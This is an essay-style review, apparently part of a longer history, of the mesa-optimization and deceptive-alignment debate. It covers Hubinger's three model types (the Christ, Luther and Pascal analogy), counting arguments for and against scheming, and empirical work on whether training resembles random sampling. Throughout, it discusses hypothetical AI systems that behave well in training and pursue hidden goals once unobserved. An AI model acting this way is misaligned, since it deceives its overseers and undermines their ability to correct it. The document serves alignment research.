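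"Risks from Learned Optimization" hypothesizes that several features of training can make a mesa-optimizer less likely to appear but make its objective more likely to be misaligned, or the reverse.

| Feature of training | Effect on whether a mesa-optimizer appears | Effect on its objective |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model capacity | More likely | Makes the base objective easier to represent |
| Preference for short descriptions | More likely | Favours simple proxies and possibly deception |
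| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Favours proxies that save computation, but counts against deception |
| Memory that carries over between steps | More likely | May help the network learn what training scores before its objective changes |
| Search written by programmers | Less likely | Lets programmers set or train the objective more directly |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem could be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger later questioned this in a post on minimal circuits.

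"Risks from Learned Optimization" also said that the machine learning systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. It included no experimental demonstration of mesa-optimization, partly because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer to test a network against. One reader thought the paper's definition might not fit future systems, because humans have broad abilities without one clear, fixed objective, and trained networks could turn out the same way. That would weaken the paper's account of what a mesa-optimizer does in new situations, but it wouldn't make such a network safe.

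### Where the ideas came from

"Risks from Learned Optimization" builds directly on earlier alignment writing. Hubinger and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's article on daemons when they explain why they want a new term, and they take their measure of optimization in bits from an essay he wrote in 2008. They cite Christiano's post on the universal prior for the claim about shortest programs, and his question about minimal circuits for the conjecture about circuits. They also credit Christiano with the distinction between absorbing the base objective and merely modelling it, and list him first in their acknowledgements. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Hubinger as a former OpenAI intern who had worked on theoretical safety research with Christiano.

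Scott Garrabrant, one of the paper's five authors, had also co-written the survey *Embedded Agency* with Demski, who is thanked in the acknowledgements. The paper's evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues.

Solomonoff and Hutter do not appear in the bibliography, so the universal prior seems to enter the paper through Christiano. Schmidhuber's work on program search and Karpathy's essay are also missing. The bibliography includes a paper Sutskever co-wrote on networks that learn to learn, but not his lecture on circuit search.

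### How later accounts retold it

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains the paper to a general audience. His main example is a robot trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket. It might instead learn to throw red things at bright objects, and if it were clever enough, it would keep putting strawberries in the bucket until people stopped watching.

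Alexander keeps some important caveats. He writes that gradient descent could "in theory" produce a mesa-optimizer, that no full ones were known to exist, and that optimizers don't have to work better than systems that act on instinct. But he also argues that planning helps in so many situations that we should expect gradient descent to "stumble across" planning agents eventually. This leaves out reachability, since an algorithm can be extremely useful and still have no path of small improvements leading to it. He doesn't discuss inductive bias or time penalties, although he tells readers that the paper covers factors that make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. He also presents a version of the deceptive strawberry-picker as the most likely outcome, a ranking the paper didn't make.

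AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports a more guarded forecast from Shah, an AI safety researcher thanked in the 2019 paper for his feedback. He gave about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, a 30–40% chance that it would come from essentially current techniques, and, if both happened, about a 70% chance that it would be a mesa-optimizer. The whole scenario therefore has a probability of roughly 10–14%. According to the summary of his reasoning about that scenario, gradient descent is so simple and inefficient that training "will have to produce a mesa optimizer" to achieve sophisticated learning. This claim is stronger than any in the paper, whose toy model gives a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in varied environments but doesn't show that they are necessary.

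*my naive take on risks from learned optimization*, a less prominent summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, kept more of the conditions. It warns readers to expect mistakes, but says that a preference for simplicity makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, while too little memory or too little power to find one makes it less likely.

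## Does counting programs show that training will produce schemers?

The 2019 paper on learned optimization gave no probability that training would produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Several later authors tried to use the number of possible schemers to predict whether training would produce one. Critics replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything, and since then the dispute has mostly been about what to count.

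### Three models with the same score

Hubinger made his own attempt in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. He assumes that training has become so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then get a perfect score. He explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it to stay out of hell.

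A model like Christ is *internally aligned*: it has the developers' objective as its own. A model like Luther is *corrigibly aligned*: its goal is a pointer to whatever the developers want. A model like Pascal is *deceptively aligned*, or a schemer. All three behave the same way in training and get the same score, so which one appears depends on the inductive bias of the training method. Hubinger wasn't sure how that bias works, so he considered one world in which the path of training matters a great deal and another in which training nearly always ends at the same simple solution.

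Where the path matters, he expects a model to start with rough proxies and to learn about the world, including its own training, while those proxies are still improving. He thinks it is unlikely to become internally aligned, because it would have to perfect the proxies before it understood that it was in training. To become corrigibly aligned, it would need a pointer to exactly the right thing, and pointers are easy to get slightly wrong, as when a duckling takes the first creature it sees for its mother. To become deceptive, it would only need its existing proxies to turn into long-term goals. It could then work out for itself that it should behave well for now.

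This argument compares the steps gradient descent would have to take rather than counting models, so objections to counting don't apply to it. But Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, doubted that the change is as small as it sounds, because a long-term goal makes no difference to a model that can't yet plan over long periods.

For the case where the training path doesn't matter, Hubinger begins by counting the models of each kind. There is essentially one Christ. There are several Luthers, because one can point to the Bible in different ways, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, provided he cares about it in the long run. Hubinger treats these counts as a rough guide to simplicity, because the more models of some kind there are, the fewer bits it takes to pick out one of them.

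To make the comparison more concrete, he divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and an objective. Every capable model needs the first two parts, so he compares only the objectives. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, and a corrigibly aligned model has to store a pointer that picks it out. A deceptive model can store whatever long-term goal is simplest, such as collecting gold coins, and that goal takes no more space to store when the developers ask for something complicated.

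Kirk also had a good answer to this. A deceptive model needs information about what training rewards, so its world model must already contain a description of the training objective that its planning procedure can look up. An aligned model could use the same description as its goal, adding only a short pointer to it. The complexity of what the developers want would then add the same length to both programs, and the remaining comparison would be between the length of the pointer and the length of a simple goal.

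A penalty on computation would disfavor deceptive models, but Hubinger doubts that it would help. He cites results from a translation task in which the smallest model able to fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a strong preference for less computation makes models generalize badly. But a smaller model also has fewer weights to describe, so the same result could also be evidence against a preference for short descriptions.

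When a reader asked for numbers, Hubinger put the chance of deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments indefinitely, and at about 70% for GPT-style language models. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment at about 60%. He asked people not to take these figures too seriously. Paul Christiano, who put the total risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20%, found the 60% quite implausible.

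### From "more" to "probably"

The step from numbers to probabilities is easiest to see in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment*, which uses the same three figures. Among the models that optimize for the training objective, deceptive ones are likely to be more numerous, so a model picked at random would probably be deceptive. The post calls this "the default expectation" for SGD too, and leaves it to anyone who disagrees to show that SGD systematically favours aligned models. The sampling claim has become the starting point, with the burden of proof on those who doubt it. (The post goes on to argue that SGD does favour deception, but that is a further argument about training.)

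Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains the version of the counting argument that critics usually quote. In this version, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity over which training rewards the model. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers score highly, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

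Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and prefers a "hazy" one. He argues that because there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He also thinks that some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming that he finds convincing, so a refutation would affect those arguments too.

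### What 992 addition problems show

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attempt at a refutation. It presents a parody with the same structure. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that overfits (fits the training data but fails on new data) can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

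Their example is a network trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The training data contained 992 of the problems. A function that gets those right can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the data. That number has about 430 million digits.

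Almost all of these functions are useless for addition. A function drawn at random would get about one in 19,999 unseen problems right, or roughly 5,000 out of nearly 100 million. Yet trained networks do generalize to problems outside the training data.

The eight-row example from the start of this history has the same problem, with much smaller numbers. On each of its two missing rows, two of the four functions that fit output 0 and two output 1. If all functions count equally, this even split on unseen rows remains whatever the training data contain, so a learner that sampled functions this way could never learn anything about a new case. Any network that does better than chance on new data is evidence that training does not weight all functions equally.

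Networks can express the bad functions, so limited expressiveness doesn't make the count too high. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. The researchers found that such networks exist close to the ones SGD normally reaches, even though SGD avoids them.

The parody is less convincing against the hazy argument. Belrose and Pope think it defeats that argument too, because there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. But before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight, and many researchers did. They changed their minds because experiments showed that networks generalize. Under Carlsmith's hazy argument, scheming should likewise get substantial weight until there is comparable evidence. The parody doesn't show that this is a mistake,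 though it does show that the weight should fall quickly once there is evidence about what training favours.

### Should every possibility count equally?

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If one instead counts every orientation in space as an outcome, the principle fails, because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. If one counts only two outcomes, that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event gets a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether because its answer depends on how one divides the outcomes.

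Alex Turner, whose related essay from March 2024 grew out of a draft of theirs, thinks the mistake is instead that both the parody and the original count the wrong things. Some evidence suggests that a function's share of parameter space is a fair guide to how often SGD finds it. To fix the argument, someone would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which Turner thinks is far harder than counting functions. He now regards two of his own published papers about power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments.

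Turner argues that counting gives almost no evidence that models will scheme after learning to predict text and receiving light training from human feedback. He excludes systems that people deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. Hubinger's 90% figure was for reinforcement learning in complex environments, which is much closer to the systems Turner excludes.

If Belrose and Pope are right that indifference is always a mistake, no better count can repair the argument. A count over the right space might work if Turner is right, though nobody yet knows how to do one.

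### Can a goal be swapped out?

A more modest version of the principle of indifference might allow counting schemers but not counting functions that overfit. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, one could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours.

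Belrose and Pope argue against the idea that a network has a "goal slot" whose contents one could change to make the network pursue something new, while leaving the rest of it the same. They call this view *goal realism*. According to the alternative, *goal reductionism*, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and saying that it has a goal is a way of summarizing them. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that fully separating goals from abilities is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that would be useful only for goals it doesn't have.

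They also doubt that an explicit objective inside a system would control its behaviour in the way people fear. A hospital planning system might ask a language model for many plans for an operation, score each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that the scorer wrongly rates as low-risk, such as a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits. The result is bad for patients but isn't scheming.

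Belrose and Pope's last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because either aim would catch the same flies. They answer that the frog has no precise inner aim, and that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer deals better with Fodor's puzzle than with the practical question of how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations. One commenter replied by pointing to South Korea, where fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

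The objection to goal slots still weakens the counting argument for scheming somewhat, because the argument depends on them. Counting 1,000 schemers with 1,000 different goals requires assuming that the goal can vary while the model's knowledge and planning stay the same. Hubinger makes that assumption when he divides a model into three parts, though he said in the talk that he didn't necessarily expect real models to look like this. A network made of overlapping habits might have no separate part that holds a goal. But it might still come to pursue one goal fairly consistently, as some people do, without storing it in one place.

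### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to the parody in the comments, saying that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted algorithms. His example was training data that are points on a straight line. He argued that a huge number of programs continue the line, because one can take the shortest and add comments or other useless bits. If one counts functions instead, all of these programs count as a single way to continue the line, while there are many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else, which would imply that a learner should memorize.

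Programs of exactly 20 bits, of which there are about a million, illustrate the effect. Suppose a general rule takes 8 bits and a lookup table of the training data takes 18, and that the computer can detect where each ends. A program that begins with the rule can have anything in its other 12 bits, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 versions of it. A program that begins with the lookup table has only 2 bits left, so there are 4 versions. Those 4 include any that behave differently on new inputs, because identical programs can't behave differently. If every program counts equally, the rule outweighs the table by 1,024 to 1.

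This is a good answer to the parody. One way of counting does predict generalization, so the failure of another doesn't discredit them all. Belrose objected that Hubinger had stopped being indifferent and was assuming that short programs are more likely. Hubinger answered that he had only assumed that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows. Both descriptions are accurate. The count gives every string of bits the same weight, but this gives some functions far more weight than others. The assumption is the choice to be indifferent between strings rather than functions.

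It is less clear that Hubinger had always counted this way. In a 2022 talk he said there was essentially one Christ, but there would have been a vast number if he had been counting programs or settings of the weights. When a commenter raised this, he replied that the talk had explained the argument at a very high level, and that the counting arguments he likes have always been about parameterizations. The talk repeatedly discusses how many bits each model needs, which supports him. But he also agreed that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count over it effectively, and Turner took this as a concession that the valid version of the argument doesn't yet exist.

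Belrose's more basic objection was that training adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. It doesn't search over Turing machines or circuits of different lengths, so Solomonoff's prior, the speed prior and penalties on circuit size don't apply. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he was using program length only to show how to reason consistently. The 20-bit example supports him on this narrow point, because all its programs have the same length and the short rule still has the highest count.

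Belrose's objection still applies in a different form. In the example, useless bits leave a program's behaviour unchanged by construction. To extend the padding argument to neural networks, someone would have to show with experiments that spare weights play the same role, that functions with short programs therefore take up more of parameter space, and that SGD finds functions in roughly those proportions.

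Belrose and Pope also suggest that the literature on scheming seems to take its inspiration from Christiano's speculations about hostile agents in Solomonoff induction. The 2019 paper cites Christiano's post, which establishes a link but doesn't show that the whole worry came from there. One commenter objected that concerns about scheming are much older and that arguments about machine learning never rely on simulated civilizations.

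### How the costs decide the answer

This example applies the padded count to schemers, using invented bit lengths. Suppose that all the models already understand their training and can plan. An aligned goal takes 10 bits to specify. Another 1,000 long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and each takes 15 bits. Each row of the table counts specifications that are exactly 30 bits long.

| Bits for the aligned goal | Bits for each scheming goal | Aligned versions | Scheming versions | Schemers to aligned models |
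|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1,048,576 | 32,768,000 | 31 to 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 1,048,576 | 32,000 | 1 to 33 |
| 20 | 25 | 1,024 | 32,000 | 31 to 1 |

With the first set of bit counts, the aligned goal is 32 times as common as any particular scheming goal, but schemers are more common overall because there are 1,000 scheming goals. If scheming needs 10 more bits, for instance because it requires something in the network that honest behaviour doesn't, the odds of a schemer fall to about 1 to 33. If the aligned goal is also 10 bits more complicated, schemers are again more common. The number of scheming goals is the same in every row, so the odds change only because the assumed bit counts do.

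The figure of 1,000 also adds less than it seems to, because it takes about 10 bits to say which of 1,000 goals a model has. Together, the 1,000 goals of 15 bits have the same weight as a single specification of about 5 bits, which might read "in the long run, pursue whatever comes next". Steven Byrnes makes this point in a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where he calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A list of all the goals an AI might have is much longer than a list that contains only helpfulness. The same comparison can be made in terms of simplicity, since "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next can fill in the goal.

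The result therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify "have some long-term goal" compared with "do what training scores", plus any extra bits that scheming requires. In the first row of the table, about 5 extra bits for scheming would make the odds even. Hubinger uses the same unit when he asks how many bits "underwater" developers are, meaning how much pressure towards aligned models they would have to add. Ten bits might be manageable, while 10,000 might mean rebuilding the way we train models. He said it was unclear which is closer to the truth. Without at least a rough estimate of these bit counts, we can't use the repaired argument to work out the probability of scheming or even which outcome is more likely.

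Some of the later dispute is in effect about which row to use. Carlsmith discusses the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, including deciding to game its training. Hubinger thinks this reasoning takes time to run but doesn't make the program's description longer, because a capable planner can work it out when it needs to. A critic replied that a network can carry out those steps only if some of its weights are set to perform them, which leaves fewer weights free to vary and so reduces the number of schemers in parameter space.

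Byrnes adds that anyone asking about a powerful AGI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so scheming's need for those abilities shouldn't count against it. This is right for abilities that an aligned AGI would also have, but it doesn't cover whatever makes a model use them against its developers. Byrnes agrees that counting gives negligible evidence of danger for systems in which scheming isn't already a realistic possibility.

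A reviewer of the essay asked what purpose the counting serves if the argument rests entirely on simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the weight goes to goals people wouldn't want. That claim depends on the weightings, so a long list of possible goals doesn't establish it.

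### Simple in what sense?

Much of the difficulty lies in the word "simple". Carlsmith finds discussions of this topic "often problematically vague", both about which notion of simplicity people mean and about how SGD is supposed to select for it. Belrose and Pope argue that if a simple hypothesis is one with a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and one can't use it to find out what is likely. If it means whatever networks favour, one has to study networks to find out what that is.

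They give two reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it sees a subtle sign that nobody is watching. The first reason is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it can spread a long chain over many passes through the network. The second is more interesting, but developers deliberately train models to change their behaviour sharply in response to small differences, such as when a model refuses one request and grants another with almost the same wording.

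On this basis Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their case against the strict counting argument is much better than their case for this number. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but to justify a probability this low they would need strong evidence that training avoids schemers. Two tentative observations about inductive bias don't provide it. Carlsmith also replied that their essay doesn't cover all the main arguments, because some in his report concern how goals develop during training and depend less on counting.

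### Drawing at random from what?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments with one made by creationists, who count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. This ignores that evolution moves in small steps between things that already work. The protein for seeing green, for example, would be very hard to assemble from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the protein for seeing red. Gyges finds the same mistake in Yudkowsky's essay on the space of possible minds, and considers that mistake the core of MIRI's case that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

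A LessWrong post from May 2026 makes the objection more precise with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. How likely is a random straight line between two points on the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If one picks the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
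- If one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4.

Each method makes different things equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until we know how the line is produced. According to the post, the same is true of an AI's goals.

A commenter replied that almost any way of describing the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless one deliberately built in a preference for them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then suggested a specific space, every setting of the weights in an enormous language model, and argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The author thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce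 something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produced clever animals with legs without much difficulty.

By the end their views were close. The commenter thought almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the initial odds. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train these systems.

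The examples of proteins and legs are a good objection to counting all possible minds, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, which counts only models that already get high reward. Natural selection favoured legs because animals with legs left more offspring, but reward can't favour an aligned model over a schemer that scores equally well. Any advantage for the aligned model has to come from the inductive bias of training.

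## Does real training behave like a draw from a space of programs?

Researchers can measure the inductive bias of training, at least in small networks. Some work out which algorithm a trained network runs, which shows what weights can encode and what training sometimes finds. Others test whether training behaves like a random draw by sampling weights at random, keeping the networks that fit the training data, and comparing those with trained networks.

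### Addition on a circle

A small network that learned to add is one of the clearest examples of a learned algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The answer for 50 and 80, which sum to 130, is 17. The network had one layer and about 227,000 weights, and it trained on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs.

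The network soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement "grokking".

By then the network was doing trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle, so 50 becomes 159° and 80 becomes 255°. Together they make 414°, which points the same way as 54°, the angle for 17. The network stores the angles' sines and cosines and combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, rather than adding the angles directly. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total, so the right answer, which has no gap, scores 1.

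On a single circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 to a number turns the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively. If all five count equally, the correct answer in the example above, 17, scores 5, and 18 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10^(−7) to 4.7 × 10^(−8).

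The researchers also found that the trigonometric mechanism had developed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized. Without such a penalty, grokking didn't occur. So in this case the preference for the general method came partly from the added penalty, and the result doesn't show that plain gradient descent has the same preference.

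*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the finding, but other networks solve the same problem differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the "clock" and found others, including the "pizza". Some networks ran several at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns.

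If two networks give the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, they compute the same function, so "clock" and "pizza" must refer to different programs. This is good evidence that training finds programs in a meaningful sense. But the odds of getting each program depend on the training settings, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single weighting over programs.

The addition network isn't a planner. It scores 113 answers, but any classifier scores its possible answers, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't count typical classifiers as optimizers. Games such as chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, are better places to look for learned planning, because researchers can check whether a network represents moves it hasn't made yet and whether changing that representation changes the moves it makes.

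### Guessing the weights

The simplest way to test the sampling claim is *guess and check*. A computer draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it doesn't. The final network is a random draw from the weight settings that fit the training examples. For the single unit in the eight-row example, one draw in 16 fits, so this takes 16 tries on average.

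If networks with randomly guessed parameters do as well on new data as trained ones, gradient descent can't be the main reason that networks generalize. The explanation would be that parameter settings that generalize well take up much more of parameter space than those that don't. Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and named it the *volume hypothesis*.

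Experiments have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang's group found that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent, and that its generalization improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and widening the networks helped only gradient descent.

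Two methods can also be equally accurate and find different functions. Mingard and colleagues, including Valle Pérez, examined this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between ten thousand and a million networks until each fit the training data perfectly, and recorded how often SGD arrived at each function. They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting each function by randomly choosing among the network settings that fit the data.

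The two sets of numbers correlated closely, and the same small group of functions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and isn't the primary source of inductive bias, though they also reported second-order differences between optimizers. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko are more cautious in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), because the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that don't directly apply to practical networks.

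In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues studied the functions that networks compute when their weights are random. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. This resembles the universal prior, although the complexity measures are only stand-ins for program length. The bias towards simple functions also depends on the network, since pushing one towards "chaotic" behaviour weakens the bias and makes generalization worse.

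### How to estimate a tiny probability

Guess and check becomes hopeless as the training data grow. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. If a random network has an even chance of getting each yes-or-no label right, about one in 4.3 billion will get all 32 right. With 600 examples and ten possible labels, the figure would be about one in 10^600.

Pakman and colleagues got further by applying the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The algorithm starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly proposes flipping a few of them, usually three to nine. A plain random walk would spend nearly all its time among useless networks, because there are so many of them. So each time the walk visits a particular combination of training and test accuracy, the algorithm makes it less likely to return to that combination.

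Eventually every combination gets about the same number of visits. If one combination needs a penalty a thousand times as heavy as another's to keep the visits even, it contains about a thousand times as many networks. The researchers can then use the penalties to compare the number of networks at each test accuracy, counting only those that fit all the training data, and find the accuracy that most of them have.

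They tested three network designs, with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, using training sets of 30, 300 or 600 pictures. SGD's advantage over a random draw generally shrank as the number of pictures grew. This could explain why the experiments conflicted, because Peleg and Hein used very little data, while Yang and colleagues, whose results mostly supported the volume hypothesis, used much more.

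The explanation is sensible, but even 600 pictures is only 1% of the usual training set for the digits, and most networks don't restrict their weights to −1 and 1. Also, in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage of good solutions disappeared once the network was wide enough.

### The room around a trained network

For larger networks, one can measure how far a trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move from the trained weights in many random directions, stopping in each when the outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold. If the network has n weights, the volume of the region within the threshold is proportional to the average of the nth power of the distance moved.

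That power makes the estimate very unstable. Their smallest network has 4,810 weights, so a distance that is 1% longer counts about 6 × 10^20 times as much. A few unusually long directions therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose get better estimates by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this bias. They also weight each point in the region by how likely random initialization is to produce it, so the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network lands in the region.

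For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is about 1.2 billion bits when read as a description length, as Hinton and van Camp proposed. Such a small probability is not evidence against the sampling claim, because that claim is about draws from networks that already score well. The comparison between two networks with similar training scores matters more.

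The comparison used image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One was "poisoned", meaning its training rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of pictures while still fitting the normal training data. The poisoned network generalized worse than the ordinary one and had a smaller volume around it, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

This comparison leaves out the number of regions of each kind. If each region of bad networks were a thousand times smaller than each region of good ones, but there were a million times as many, the bad networks would still take up more space. Scherlis and Belrose also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think real training probably doesn't sample exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit to the data, and they call for more research on the weaker versions of this claim that they find reasonable.

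Taking the volume hypothesis seriously does not contradict *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which Belrose also co-wrote. Volume in parameter space is a measurable property of a network, whereas a count of imaginable goals depends on how someone lists them.

### What can one prove about a random draw?

Hubinger's reply to the overfitting parody depended on useless bits, which give a short program many versions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove something similar for neural networks. They consider weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data within certain bounds, and assume that a much smaller network could also explain the data.

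There are a great many ways to build the small network's function into the large one, because most of the large network's weights are then spare and can vary without much effect. Together these settings take up far more space than the settings that fit the data but generalize badly, provided there are enough data. The small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on new data is at most about

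wdWD/n.

Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep. The large network has about 9 million weights, but w × d × W × D is only 300,000. With 3 million examples the bound would be about 10%, even though there are three times as many weights as examples. The omitted constants could make the real bound much weaker.

The theorem proves that spare weights can act like useless bits, which is part of what Hubinger's argument lacked. But it measures simplicity by network size, not program length. It is also about a random draw, which Madhow and Wang describe as the "dumbest possible" learning rule and which nobody can feasibly carry out, so it doesn't show that SGD finds functions in the same proportions.

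Alexander and colleagues prove that the proportions can be very different. They study matrix factorization, in which a simplified network fills in a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has a simple structure, but the network could also represent tables without it. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until the networks it finds do no better than one drawn without looking at the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can generalize well on such problems.

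Intuitively, guess and check generalizes poorly with very wide networks because the entries of such a network's table behave almost like independent random numbers, so matching the measured entries reveals almost nothing about the rest. By contrast, in networks without nonlinear functions and with suitably scaled weights, adding layers improves guess and check until it generalizes perfectly.

The two papers are compatible because the bound in *Deep lifts* grows with the width of the large network. If the amount of data is fixed and the network keeps getting wider, the bound eventually becomes too loose to guarantee anything. Together, the papers suggest that a random draw can account for a lot of generalization in some networks and almost none in others.

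### The case for program synthesis

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* is the strongest recent case for describing training as a search for programs. Program synthesis means finding a program that meets a specification, and here the specification is the training data. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain those data.

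His direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. Besides the addition circuit, he discusses InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers found that, unlike a lookup table, it combines simple detectors into complicated ones and reuses parts. Its detector for dog heads takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the same edge detectors help it recognize both wheels and faces.

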